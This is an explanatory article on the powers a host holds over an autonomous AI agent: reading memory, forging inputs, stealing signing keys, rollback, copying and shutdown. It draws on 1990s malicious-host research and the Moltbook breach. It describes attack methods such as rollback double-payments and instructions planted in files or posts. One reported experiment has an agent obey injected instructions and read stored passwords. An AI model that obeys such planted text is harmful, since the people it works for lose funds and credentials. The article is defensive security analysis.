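# What the host of an autonomous AI agent can do to it: memory, behaviour, keys and the limits of technical protection

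## What a host is and what it can do to an agent

An autonomous AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in many steps, keeps a memory, and uses tools, accounts or money. It needs a machine to run on, and that machine often belongs to somebody other than the person the agent works for. The agent's host is any party with administrative or physical control of the machine, such as the company that owns the server or an engineer who has the administrator's password. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, point out that people could in principle run agents on their own hardware but mostly rely on outside providers, for convenience and scale. Operating systems give the administrator access to files and running programs by design, so the host can control the agent without breaking in.

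### The parties, and a running example

Suppose an investor entrusts 50,000 dollars in cryptocurrency to a trading agent. A small firm has configured the agent and rents a virtual server for it from a cloud company. The server's disk holds three valuable things: a memory file with past trades and the investor's instructions, a password for the language model service, and a signing key, which is a long secret number that authorises payments from the account. The model runs on the computers of the company that sells access to it. The agent's program sends that company a description of the situation and gets back text with the next step. Grigor and colleagues describe this division as common among deployed agents, with fairly light "glue code" on the host and the model accessed through another company's interface.

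The investor is the principal, the person for whom the agent acts. The firm is the operator, the cloud company is the infrastructure provider, and the seller of the model is the model provider. In an ordinary deployment their access is very uneven:

| Party | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (investor) | What the operator reports, and any public record of the account | Her own instructions and deposits |
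| Operator (firm) | Everything on the virtual server | The agent's settings, memory, tools and keys |
| Infrastructure provider (cloud company) | The server's disk, memory and network traffic | All of these, and whether the server runs at all |
| Model provider | Every text the agent sends to the model, and every answer | The answers, the model behind them, and access to the service |

Both the operator and the cloud company are hosts here, since each has administrative control at some level. The model provider is not a host, although it can also do damage by changing an answer. The investor, whose money is at stake, has the least access of the four.

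The files in the example are realistic. OpenClaw, a widely used program for running personal agents, keeps login data for model providers, access tokens for chat services and full transcripts of past sessions in a folder on the host's disk. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises users to "Treat disk access as the trust boundary", because any user or process with access to the files can read the transcripts. Another part of the documentation advises them to regard anyone who can modify those files as a trusted operator. This is sound advice for a laptop at home, but on a rented server it means trusting whoever rents it out.

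### Six powers

A host can *read* an agent's data. The cloud company runs a hypervisor, the layer of software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, and can use it to inspect the memory of each. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, lists conversation histories, stored documents and service credentials among the data exposed at this level. In the trading example, a host that reads the memory file learns what the agent plans to buy. It can then buy first and sell to the agent at a higher price, and the agent's own records would show nothing unusual.

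With write access, the host can also *alter* what the agent works with. It might add a line to the memory file saying that the investor has approved a new payee, or change an incoming price from the exchange. It might send the agent's questions to a cheaper model than the one the investor was promised. It can even rewrite the model's answer before the program acts on it, in which case the quality of the model's judgement makes no difference.

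The third power is to *sign*. Whoever copies the signing key can move the 50,000 dollars from any computer, and the payment will look exactly like one of the agent's own. The password for the model service is hardly safer, because it is usually a bearer credential, which works for anyone who presents it. According to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' logins to hardware, current authorisation standards issue bearer tokens by default and do not specify where the client should keep its keys.

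A host may also let the agent work undisturbed and *withhold* its output. It can delay a sell order by ten minutes while the price falls. It can also run twenty copies of the agent with different settings and show the investor only the record of the most successful one. Every line of that record would be genuine, which makes the selective disclosure hard to detect.

An agent's whole state is data, so the host can *copy or rewind* it. The host can easily make twenty copies, or restore the agent to an earlier saved state so that it forgets what has happened since, which is usually called rollback. Rollback can also make an agent repeat a payment. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a checkpoint just before a payment. Banks' software normally recognises a repeated payment by its reference number, and a conventional program sends the same number when it retries.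 A language model writes the request afresh with a new number, so the bank books a second payment. In their test, which used a coding agent running on Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank, all ten rewound runs paid twice, while none of the ten runs without a checkpoint did.

Zheng and colleagues also rewound an agent to the moment after a manager had approved the deletion of one customer's data. The agent then had its single-use approval back and didn't remember using it, so an insider could have it use the approval on a different customer. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only the approval's signature, but failed every time when the server kept its own list of used approvals. The trials were very few and used simulated services, but they suggest that the remedy has to be a record that whoever rewinds the agent cannot also rewind. Protecting the saved state against tampering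 would not be enough. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an attack on the agent framework Hermes that forges neither the saved state nor the result of a security check. An ordinary rollback brings back a malicious version of some files, while the agent keeps its earlier verdict that the files passed the check.

Lastly, the host can stop the agent. For a trading agent with open positions, this may be as costly as theft because the market keeps moving. Businesses already face this risk with ordinary software. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner backed by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data despite fully paid licences, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Microsoft restored the services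 days later, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

### Why encrypting disks and connections does not help

The server in the example may well have an encrypted disk and encrypted connections already, but these don't protect data while a program is using it. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a paper by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body for hardware protection, distinguishes data at rest (on a disk), data in transit (on a network) and data in use (in memory while a program processes it). Encryption is routine for the first two, but an ordinary program needs the data it is using to be unencrypted. To sign a payment, it needs the actual digits of the signing key, and to put the memory file into a question for the model, it needs the actual words. The key to the encrypted disk also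 has to be in memory for as long as the machine reads from that disk.

Some mathematical methods make it possible to compute on data that stays encrypted or is split among several parties. Forough and colleagues put the resulting slowdown at a factor of 100 to 10,000 and consider these methods impractical for interactive work with large language models.

Encrypted connections don't protect against the host for the same reason, since each end has to keep the session key in memory. Taubmann, Freidrich and colleagues (2016) built a tool that extracts this key from a virtual machine's memory from the outside and decrypts the traffic, without altering the connection or the application. They meant it for detecting malware, but a host could use it on a customer. A later tool, *X-Ray-TLS*, also works on newer versions of the protocol and needs only standard operating system features. *Extracting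 Secrets from Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2019) presents a way for a malicious hypervisor to find and steal connection, login and disk keys even from virtual machines whose memory is encrypted by an early version of the chipmaker AMD's protection.

### Malicious, compromised and compelled hosts

A malicious host attacks the agent deliberately. The agent's operator is often a more plausible attacker than a criminal data centre, since it knows what the agent does and may profit from the agent's trades. Grigor and colleagues cite cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

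A compromised host is one that an intruder has taken over. In 2012 a thief obtained customer-support privileges at the hosting company Linode, found out which customers kept bitcoin wallets on their servers, restarted those machines and changed the administrator passwords. IEEE Spectrum's *Thousands of Bitcoins stolen in a hack on Linode* reports that the attack affected eight customer accounts and took more than 46,000 bitcoins, worth about 200,000 dollars at the time. The thief did not need the customers' own passwords, because a weakness in Linode's control panel for configuring machines gave access to their accounts. The trading agent's signing key would be exposed in much the same way as those wallets.

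A compelled host acts on the order of a court or a government. In January 2026, Microsoft confirmed that it had given the FBI the recovery keys for three encrypted laptops under a search warrant (TechRepublic, *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears*, 2026). Microsoft had copies of the keys in its cloud, although it did not run the laptops. The company receives about twenty such requests a year, and HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims* adds that it often cannot help because the user never stored a key there. Such an order can obtain only what the recipient is able to hand over, which is a reason to design systems in which the host has little to give.

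An outsider cannot always tell which kind of host they are dealing with. In 2023 the operator of jabber.ru, a messaging service, reported that somebody had intercepted encrypted traffic to its servers at the hosting companies Hetzner and Linode, using a certificate issued without the operator's authority. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* treats the German state as probably responsible, but allows that the companies might have complied with a request voluntarily. The kind of host matters more for the remedy than for the harm. A contract or the fear of losing customers may restrain a host that is tempted to cheat, but neither restrains an intruder, and a court order may override both.

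### Why an agent is more exposed than a web service

The host of a rented server has the same six powers over an ordinary web shop, but Forough and colleagues think that securing agents involves more than ordinary cloud security. In a conventional service, programmers fix the logic in advance and keep it separate from the data, whereas an agent's next action depends on whatever text its language model receives. An attacker can therefore change the agent's behaviour by changing a sentence, without changing the program code. Agents also accumulate secrets. A web service can often discard a customer's data after each request, but an agent that has worked for a year stores a year of conversations, documents and passwords.

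The third difference is that no person checks the agent's intermediate steps. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, ran a small experiment with an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that could read files, run commands and call web services. The agent followed instructions planted in the files in nine runs out of ten. When the machine's settings contained passwords, the agent accessed them in all ten runs. Ten runs with one model are too few to establish exact rates, and simple defences lowered the rates substantially. But the attacker could only place text where the agent would read it, and Goel assumes that the infrastructure itself works as it should.

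Research on agent security often makes that assumption. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, leaves out physical attacks and any compromise of the host's operating-system kernel. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), on malicious instructions that persist in an agent's memory, assumes the attacker has no administrator rights on the host. These choices are reasonable for the problems the papers address, but the resulting defences run on the host's machine, so a hostile host can switch them off.

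### Protections, and what counts as a residual risk

Three measures recur in attempts to limit the host. One is a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), processor hardware that isolates and encrypts a running program so that the machine's administrator cannot read or alter it. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires a TEE to provide some assurance that unauthorised parties, who may include the machine's owner, cannot view or change data in use or change the code. A TEE that protects a whole virtual machine is called a confidential virtual machine.

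*Remote attestation* is a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the code it has loaded. The investor, or software acting for her, can check it remotely before handing over a key or money. It does not show whether the code is any good.

*Threshold signing* splits a signing key among several parties, so that a set number of them, say two of three, must cooperate to sign. A host with one share cannot empty the account alone. After the Linode theft, Gavin Andresen, then Bitcoin's lead programmer and one of the victims, proposed a similar scheme in which wallets would have two private keys that the owner could keep in separate places.

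A residual risk is something a host can still do when the protective measures work as designed. One example is stopping the agent, because current TEEs do not try to guarantee availability. Forough and colleagues note that a cloud company can refuse to start a protected machine, slow it down or end it. They also include rollback, unless the system has another way to detect it, and the misuse of data after the agent has sent it elsewhere. Invasive physical attacks on the chip are also residual risks if the manufacturer never promised to withstand them. A programming error in a TEE that the manufacturer later repairs does not count, because it is a failure of the measure itself.

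How serious such a risk is depends on the attacker. The consortium says it aims to make an attack on a running program no longer "economically or logically viable", but concedes that nation states and some academic institutions may judge this differently. A host may also judge it differently if the agent on its server controls $50 million rather than $50,000.

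## Mobile agents in the 1990s and the malicious-host problem

Computer scientists identified most of the host's powers in the 1990s, a quarter of a century before agents built on language models. Several programming languages let a running program move with its data to another computer on the network and continue there. Researchers called such a program a mobile agent. It could search a large database by moving to the database server, which was often more efficient than copying the data to the user. Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle, in *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?* (2003), also saw a use for mobile agents on portable devices, which had slow, costly connections and were often offline. The owner could send out an agent to compare prices and collect the results later.

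The trading agent in the running example stays on one rented server. A mobile agent would visit many, including those of the companies it was bargaining with.

### An agent that shops for air tickets

Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, in *Security for Mobile Agents* (1996), imagine a customer who sends an agent to find a flight. The agent queries United Airlines' server for fares, stores the answer, then moves to American Airlines' server and does the same. It compares the offers, moves to the cheaper airline's server and books.

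American's server has the agent in its memory while the agent compares fares, so the server can raise United's fare in the agent's records. Or it can change the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, so that the agent jumps straight to the step that books with American.

United can cheat too, although the agent visits it first. Suppose the customer wants two seats and United expects American to be cheaper. United's server changes the number of seats from two to 100 and sends the agent on to American, where it books 100 seats at the low fare. American's flight then appears full, so later customers have to fly United.

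Farmer and colleagues propose a remedy for each kind of fraud. The sender can digitally sign whatever should stay constant during the trip, such as the number of seats, and the agent can make its critical decisions on a neutral machine, for instance the travel agency's. Later schemes that Claessens and colleagues survey also protect the offers collected on the way. Each host signs its offer together with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the earlier offers and the name of the next host. American then can't change United's fare without invalidating a signature. But American can still skip the comparison, so the neutral machine remains necessary.

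An altered agent can also harm its owner directly. Farmer and colleagues were designing agents that would visit the computers in a network, list the programs running there and report home. A hostile host could swap the addresses of the agent's home and the machine under inspection in the agent's data, then restart the agent. The agent would then inspect its own home and send the list of programs to the attacker. Its code would be unchanged, so the author's signature on the code would still be valid. A signature on a language-model agent's code would likewise remain valid if the host added a false line to the agent's memory file.

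### What seemed possible in 1996

Farmer and colleagues sorted the security goals for mobile agents by how achievable they were. They had in mind an open network in which many hosts belong to competitors or adversaries. Their main conclusions were these:

| Goal | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm who wrote and sent the agent, and that its code is unchanged | Easy | The author and the sender can sign it |
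| Keep the agent secret while it travels | Easy | The two hosts can encrypt the transfer if they are willing |
| Notice that an agent's data is in a harmful state | Possible with new techniques | The agent can carry a test of its own data, which the author has signed |
| Know that a host runs genuine software | Impossible | Any checking program on that host could itself be a fake |
| Make a host run the agent correctly, or to the end | Impossible | The agent is passive, and the host decides what to execute |
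| Hide code, data or a usable key from the host | Impossible | The host must be able to read what it executes |
| Tell an agent from its copy | Impossible | The agent has no key of its own, so the signed parts of both are identical |

Checking an agent's result afterwards doesn't help much in establishing whether the host ran it correctly, because a customer who sends an agent to find the cheapest fare doesn't already know the answer. She could send test agents whose answers she can predict, but Farmer and colleagues expected a clever dishonest host to behave well on such tests for a long time.

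They warned that if an agent carries keys, "Someone will peek." They therefore expected the ticket agent to make only a reservation, and the customer to pay separately from her own machine. Yee (1997), in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents*, agreed that standard software agents cannot keep cryptographic keys secret, because a malicious server can see their complete internal state. For a trading agent, the same precaution would mean that the investor approves every trade herself, which defeats much of the purpose of having the agent.

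Farmer and colleagues qualified the word "impossible" in a footnote, noting that a sender with some assurance about the host's hardware and operating system can make sure that a valid version of a program is running. Remote attestation tries to provide such assurance. Farmer and colleagues also thought that a large organisation such as the US Department of Defense might run a closed network whose hosts could trust one another, but that this would be unusual in commerce.

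### Hohl's attack model

Fritz Hohl, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, wanted a formal basis for testing proposed defences. *A Model of Attacks of Malicious Hosts Against Mobile Agents* (Hohl, 1998) describes two abstract machines. One runs the agent, and the other runs an attack program that can access and control every component of the first machine from outside.

Claessens and colleagues list the attacks that Hohl identified. A host can spy on and manipulate the agent's code, data and control flow (the order in which instructions run). It can pose as a different host or listen to the agent's exchanges with other agents. When the agent requests something from the operating system, such as the time, the host can return a false answer. The host can also refuse to run the agent or, as Claessens and colleagues add, run it more than once.

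This list comes close to the powers of a modern host. It does not separately include signing in the agent's name, but a host that can read the key can do that. It also omits showing only the most favourable of several genuine results, which a host can do if it can run the agent repeatedly.

### Checking the previous host's work

*A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 1999) uses the example of an agent that buys flowers. The agent goes from shop to shop, records the lowest price and buys from the cheapest shop with electronic coins. A coin is a string of bits, so a host can copy it and spend it, and the agent detects this only when its own payment fails. A host can also make the agent buy on the spot by making its tests for "this price is lower" and "this was the last shop" always come out true. This leaves no trace in the code, because the host changed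 only how the code was executed.

Hohl's protocol detects the second fraud but not the first. It relies on a *reference state*, the data and position in the program that an agent would have after an honest host ran it. The next host on the route computes this state by rerunning the previous step.

Suppose the agent has found roses for 20 dollars at shop A and arrives at shop B, which charges 25. If B runs the agent honestly, A stays recorded as the cheapest. When the agent moves on to shop C, B must send C the state in which the agent arrived, all the input it received at B (here the price of 25) and a signed copy of the state in which it left. C also gets A's signature on the arrival state, so B can't invent a different one. C then runs the agent from the arrival state with the recorded input. If B has recorded itself as the cheapest, C's result will differ, and C reports the fraud to the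 agent's owner, with B's signature on the false state as evidence. If the results agree, C runs the agent for its own shop, and the next host checks C.

Earlier methods either checked the agent's execution later or needed more machines. Giovanni Vigna had proposed that hosts keep logs, which the owner could use to repeat the execution if she became suspicious after the agent returned. Another proposal was to run each step on several independent hosts with the same data and take the majority result. Hohl thought this unrealistic because companies were unlikely to give their data to independent parties just so those parties could check on them.

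Hohl estimates that his protocol roughly doubles the resources needed to run the agent. It can require much more if the agent has searched a large database, because B has to send the input to the next host, C. C also sees that input, which B may regard as confidential. If B and C collude, C can approve whatever B did.

Some attacks leave the reference state intact. A host that only reads the agent's data changes nothing that C could detect. A host can make the agent buy something and then send on a copy from before the purchase. It can also falsify the input, because C reruns the agent with whatever input B recorded.

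The last gap is especially large for an agent built on a language model. Hohl counts everything that reaches the agent from outside as input, which in the running example includes the model's answers. If the cloud company changes "hold" to "sell" in an answer and records the changed version, an honest checker will repeat the computation and find nothing wrong.

### Computing with encrypted functions

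Reference states can expose some tampering, but they don't hide anything from the host. In 1998, Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin questioned the common belief that only special hardware could keep an agent's computation private. As Claessens and colleagues summarise the idea, the user has a secret function *f* and the host has some data *x*. The user encrypts the function and sends E(*f*) to the host, which applies it to *x* and returns the encrypted result. The user then decrypts the result to obtain *f*(*x*).

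A small example shows how anyone can compute with a function they cannot read. Suppose an insurer scores customers by the secret formula *f*(*x*) = 3*x*² + 5*x* + 2, where *x* is the number of past claims. The claims records are on somebody else's computer. The insurer chooses a secret number, say 997, and disguises each of the three coefficients by adding a random multiple of it:

- 3 becomes 3 + 41 × 997 = 40,880
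- 5 becomes 5 + 17 × 997 = 16,954
- 2 becomes 2 + 29 × 997 = 28,915

The host looks up a customer with four claims and evaluates the formula with the disguised numbers: 16 × 40,880 + 4 × 16,954 + 28,915 = 750,811. It sends the result to the insurer, which divides it by 997 and keeps the remainder, 70. Taking the remainder removes all the multiples of 997 and leaves the correct score, 3 × 16 + 5 × 4 + 2 = 70.

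The host has done the whole calculation without learning the coefficients or the score, though it knows its own *x* and can see that the formula has a squared term, a linear term and a constant. A cipher with such small numbers would be easy to break. Serious schemes rest on much harder mathematical problems, but they also let the host add hidden numbers and multiply a hidden number by a known one.

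These operations are enough to compute polynomials, which are formulas made of sums and products, such as the insurer's. According to Hohl, in 1999 the method could handle only rational polynomial functions, nobody had implemented it, and its efficiency was unknown. Even the flower agent's test of whether one price is below another does not fit naturally into this class.

Sander and Tschudin also wanted agents to be able to sign. Encrypting the signing routine would hide the key, but a host could still use the encrypted routine to sign anything. They proposed the *undetachable signature*, which ties the signing routine to the buyer's conditions. Claessens and colleagues describe a later version based on RSA, a widely used signature method. An RSA signer raises a number to a secret power *d* and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number *n*.

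Before the agent leaves, the buyer turns her name and conditions ("a ticket to Rome for at most 300 dollars") into a number *h*. She computes *k* = *h*ᵈ mod *n* and gives the agent *h* and *k*, but not *d*. An airline that wants to sell her a ticket turns its offer into a number *x* and computes *m* = *h*ˣ mod *n*, which stands for the complete contract. It also computes *k*ˣ mod *n*, which is the buyer's valid signature on *m* because *k*ˣ = *h*ᵈˣ = *m*ᵈ (mod *n*).

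The airline never had the key, and it can't sign arbitrary text, because every signature it can make this way contains *h* and therefore the buyer's conditions. A ticket for 400 dollars would visibly violate them. But the airline can still charge 299 dollars for a ticket it would otherwise have sold for 200.

### The argument from repeated runs

In the insurer's example, only the insurer learns the score. *Cryptographic security for mobile code* (Algesheimer, Cachin and colleagues, 2001) points out that computing with encrypted functions works only if the host learns none of the output. If the host is meant to learn some of it, the host can run the agent again with other inputs.

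Suppose the insurer wants the host to quote a price on the spot, so the host sees the decrypted score. The host can then work out the secret formula in three runs, however strong the encryption is. It enters zero, one and two claims, whether or not such customers exist, and gets 2, 10 and 24. The first answer is the constant. Subtracting it from the other two shows that the remaining coefficients add up to 8, and that four times the coefficient of the squared term plus twice the other is 22, so they are 3 and 5 respectively.

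A more complicated function would take more runs, but a dishonest host may not need the whole function, because it can try different inputs and keep the output that suits it best. Claessens and colleagues describe this weakness in X-Cash, a payment scheme from 1998 in which the agent carries a signed rule for how much the buyer would pay for a given offer. The signature prevents the seller from changing the rule, but the seller can still try several offers and submit the one that brings in the most money. A host uses the same method when it rewinds a language-model agent to get a better answer from it.

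Algesheimer and colleagues conclude that the host can receive output safely only if the user places at least minimal trust in a third party. They propose an online service that carries out some operations for the agent without learning anything about the encrypted computation. The host can't complete a run without the service, so it can't repeat runs at will. Tamper-proof hardware on the host's premises could replace the service.

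Their argument does not affect agents that report only to their owner. It also does not show that the third party must see the agent's secrets or know what the agent is for. But the condition is hard to avoid for the trading agent, because its output is an order to buy or sell. If the order leaves the server in readable form, the host can read it and run the agent again with a different market price.

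### Hiding everything except behaviour

A weaker goal is to let the host run the program as often as it likes, but ensure that it learns nothing from the code that it could not learn by running it. This would do little for the insurer, since three runs reveal the formula. But it would help an agent with a signing key a great deal, because even thousands of signatures from a good scheme do not reveal the key. The tool for this would be an obfuscator, a program that rewrites other programs so that they do the same thing but nobody can understand them.

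Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), define the ideal as a "virtual black box". Take any efficient attacker *A* who has the obfuscated program O(*P*) and tries to answer a yes-or-no question about *P*. There must be an efficient simulator *S* that does practically as well when it knows only the length of *P* and can submit inputs and see outputs. In symbols,

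|Pr[*A*(O(*P*)) = 1] − Pr[*S*ᴾ(1^|*P*|) = 1]| ≤ α(|*P*|),

where |*P*| is the length of the program and α is a quantity that becomes negligible as the length grows. The obfuscated program must also compute the same function as the original and be only moderately longer and slower.

Barak and colleagues prove that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs, because anyone who has a program can use it as an input. A simplified example is a program that contains a secret password and a secret reply. If it receives the password, it returns the reply. If it receives another program, it runs that program on the password and outputs "yes" if that program returns the reply. Anyone with a copy, however scrambled, can feed it to itself and get a "yes". Someone who can only send it inputs has no such program to feed in, so unless they guess the secrets, they can't distinguish it from a version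 that never returns the reply.

The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time, if the new program only approximately matches the old one, or, under widely believed assumptions, if the programs are of a very simple type. Barak and colleagues also construct signature schemes that are secure by the usual standards, but anyone who has a program that signs with the secret key can compute the key from it. An agent's developer therefore can't rely on a general-purpose obfuscator to protect whatever signing routine the agent contains.

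But Barak and colleagues call their counterexamples "somewhat contrived". Their proof does not show that secrets can be extracted from every useful program, and they leave open whether obfuscation might work for some restricted class of programs. They also suggest weaker definitions of obfuscation that the proof doesn't rule out.

A practical alternative is to hide something for a limited time. Hohl proposed scrambling an agent and giving it an expiry date, so that it would be worthless by the time somebody understood it. He admitted that he did not know whether any scrambling was hard enough, or how to calculate the date. Claessens and colleagues still thought the approach useful for secrets that are valid only briefly. The key to an account holding 50,000 dollars, however, would have to stay secret for as long as the money is there.

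### What fully homomorphic encryption has changed

When Barak and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether a secure encryption scheme could allow arbitrary computation on encrypted data. A perfect obfuscator would have provided such a scheme, so their proof ruled out one way to build it. In 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry used a different method to produce the first plausible scheme for *fully homomorphic encryption*, which removes the restriction to simple polynomials. In principle, a host can now run a language model on a conversation that it cannot read.

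Nguyen and Watkins noted in *Implementing a Fully Homomorphic Encrypted Circuit in Workspace* (2021) that most fully homomorphic encryption schemes need much more memory than conventional cryptography. They are also slow. At the slowdown of 100 to 10,000 times that Forough and colleagues report, an answer that normally takes a language model one second would take between 100 seconds and almost three hours. A 100-second wait might be acceptable for a monthly portfolio review, but not for a trading agent that has to react to prices.

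Faster computers would not remove the limit that Algesheimer and colleagues found. The result of a homomorphic computation is encrypted, and an exchange needs a readable order, so somebody has to decrypt the result. If the host has the decryption key, it can read everything. If the investor has it, she must be available for every trade. Otherwise, a third party or protected hardware has to hold the key. Homomorphic encryption also doesn't force the host to run the right program, or to run it at all. Proving that the host ran the right program requires another technique, such as the zero-knowledge proofs that developers now apply to language models.

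In a later survey, *Security in Large-Scale Open Distributed Multi-Agent Systems*, Oey, Warnier and Brazier call it "almost impossible" in practice to protect a migrating agent on hosts outside its owner's control. They consider trusted hardware the most effective remedy, though usually a more expensive one. In 1999 Hohl had set this option aside because no commercial application required such devices and so no manufacturer made them. Chipmakers have since built trusted execution environments into ordinary server processors, which an agent's operator can rent by the hour.

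## Moltbook and the question of who speaks for an agent

The hosts in 1990s research were imaginary airlines and flower shops. At the end of January 2026, tens of thousands of real agents began posting on Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit and meant only for AI agents. The agents commented on one another's posts, voted and formed communities. People were supposed to take part only through the agents they had configured. Some posts claimed consciousness, founded a religion or declared humanity obsolete, and screenshots of them spread quickly.

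The agents typically ran on OpenClaw, on machines their owners controlled, so Moltbook was not their host. But its servers held the agents' accounts, posts and private messages, and access to those servers was enough for strangers to read an agent's messages and write under its name.

### An open database

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security firm's researchers opened the site in a browser and within minutes found a database key in the code the site sends to every visitor. Such a key is harmless if the database limits which rows each user may see or change. Moltbook's database had no such limits, so the key gave full access. Fortune (2026) reported that anyone on the internet had this access, not just logged-in users. The site's founder had said publicly that AI had written all of its code.

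The database held login tokens for 1.5 million registered agents. These were bearer credentials, so an outsider could have taken over any account on the site. Wiz also found about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations contained credentials for other services, including plaintext OpenAI keys, so the leak also affected accounts outside Moltbook.

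Outsiders could write to Moltbook's database as well as read it. Wiz's researchers were able to change the title and text of an existing post even after Moltbook had closed read access to the most sensitive tables. Moltbook needed four rounds of repairs, from the evening of 31 January until 01:00 UTC the next morning. Wiz doubts that anyone can rely on the posts, votes and scores from before the repairs were finished. It also warns that an attacker could have planted instructions in posts that thousands of agents were reading.

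Wiz counted only about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register agents in bulk, and a person could post as an "agent" by sending an ordinary web request. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". But the ratio is based on who registered the accounts, so it doesn't show whether a person or a language model wrote a given post.

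Moltbook's own staff had a legitimate way to change what agents did. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Without Function* that an OpenClaw agent on Moltbook downloads a list of instructions from the site every 30 minutes and works through it. In 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files, they found six changes within 40 days. Hard limits, such as a cap on the posting rate, changed behaviour at once. Advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until it became a step on the list. A redesign of the list in early March is better evidence of the list's influence than the posting cap, which a server can enforce whatever the agents do. Daily posts fell by half after the redesign, although Moltbook had not changed the agents' code or the models behind them.

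An owner can expose an OpenClaw agent more thoroughly than Moltbook did by leaving its web-based control panel open to the internet without a password. A stranger can then give the agent orders as if they were the owner. In 2025, a thief stole funds from the trading agent aixbt through its control panel.

### Telling people from agents by their timing

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, a study from Tsinghua University, Li (2026) tried to identify which accounts people were steering. Li collected 91,792 posts and 405,707 comments by 22,020 agents, from the site's launch to 5 February. The method relies on OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent at set intervals. According to Li, Moltbook's instructions told agents to wait at least four hours between visits. An agent left to itself should therefore post fairly regularly, whereas a person may prompt it at any time.

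Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean. Suppose one account posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The mean is 4 hours, the standard deviation is 0.7 hours, and the coefficient is about 0.18. An account that posts at intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same mean but a coefficient of 1.3.

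Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Only 7,807 accounts had the three posts needed for the calculation. Of these, 26.5% were autonomous by this measure, 36.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Other evidence weakly supported this classification. For example, 28.5% of the most irregular accounts belonged to owners with no followers on X, compared with 18.3% of the most regular ones.

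Another of Li's tests used a natural experiment, an outside event that happens to affect two groups differently. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours after the security breach. When it returned on 3 February, it had cancelled all login tokens, so owners had to reconnect their agents. If irregular accounts had attentive people behind them, they should have come back sooner than others. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall.

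Li then traced the first post on each of six themes that had made Moltbook famous: machine consciousness, a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, hostility to humans, cryptocurrency promotion, secret languages, and agents' talk of "my human". None of the first posts came from a clearly autonomous account. Three of the accounts were irregular, one was in between, and two had posted too rarely to classify. Li concluded that humans had probably staged the sensational posts, using agents as intermediaries. "My human" had a simpler explanation, because the phrase appeared in Moltbook's instructions to agents.

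### Why timing is weak evidence

The result for the six themes could be due to chance, because Li could classify only four of the first authors. About 26.5% of all classified accounts counted as autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous accounts about 29% of the time (0.735⁴).

An agent can also post irregularly without human involvement, because it decides at each heartbeat whether to post. If it wakes every four hours and has a one-in-four chance of posting each time, its coefficient is √(1 − 0.25), or about 0.87. The first author of the anti-human posts had a coefficient of 0.88.

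The shutdown distorts the measure further. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with 20 such intervals and one 44-hour gap for the outage, has a mean interval of 5.9 hours and a standard deviation of 8.5. Its coefficient is therefore 1.4, so a perfectly regular agent counts as human-influenced. Li describes no correction for this. The gap may also explain part of the 87.7%, because accounts that posted before the shutdown and came back right after it have the gap in their records, while those active only before or only after do not.

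It is unclear when the site was down. Li's methods section lists it as offline from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours. Elsewhere Li gives the start as 1 February, which would fit the 44 hours. But Li's data include 101 comments from four accounts on 2 February, which falls within the supposed outage on either start date, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around the same day.

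Zerhoudi and colleagues also provide evidence against the assumption that irregular activity is human. Of the 100 most active accounts still running in early March, 99 were irregular yet plainly automated, with median intervals below four minutes. The busiest account had performed 58,995 actions at a median interval of 0.012 seconds. The two studies are not fully comparable, since Zerhoudi and colleagues also looked at comments and classed accounts as irregular from a coefficient of 0.7 upwards. But a program that works in bursts can clearly produce the pattern that Li attributes to people.

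Li's data contain a similar case. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, nearly all of them on 5 February, and their comments on the same post were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes the accounts to one person running a script. That person presumably decided to flood the site but did not compose 131,399 comments, so "human-influenced" can mean that a person wrote a comment or only that a person caused it to be posted.

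Li soon revised the study with data up to 10 February. The revision, also called *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), has noticeably different results:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Agents | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Posts needed to classify an account | 3 | 5 |
| Accounts classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |
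| Agreement with content and ownership | Weak | Practically none |

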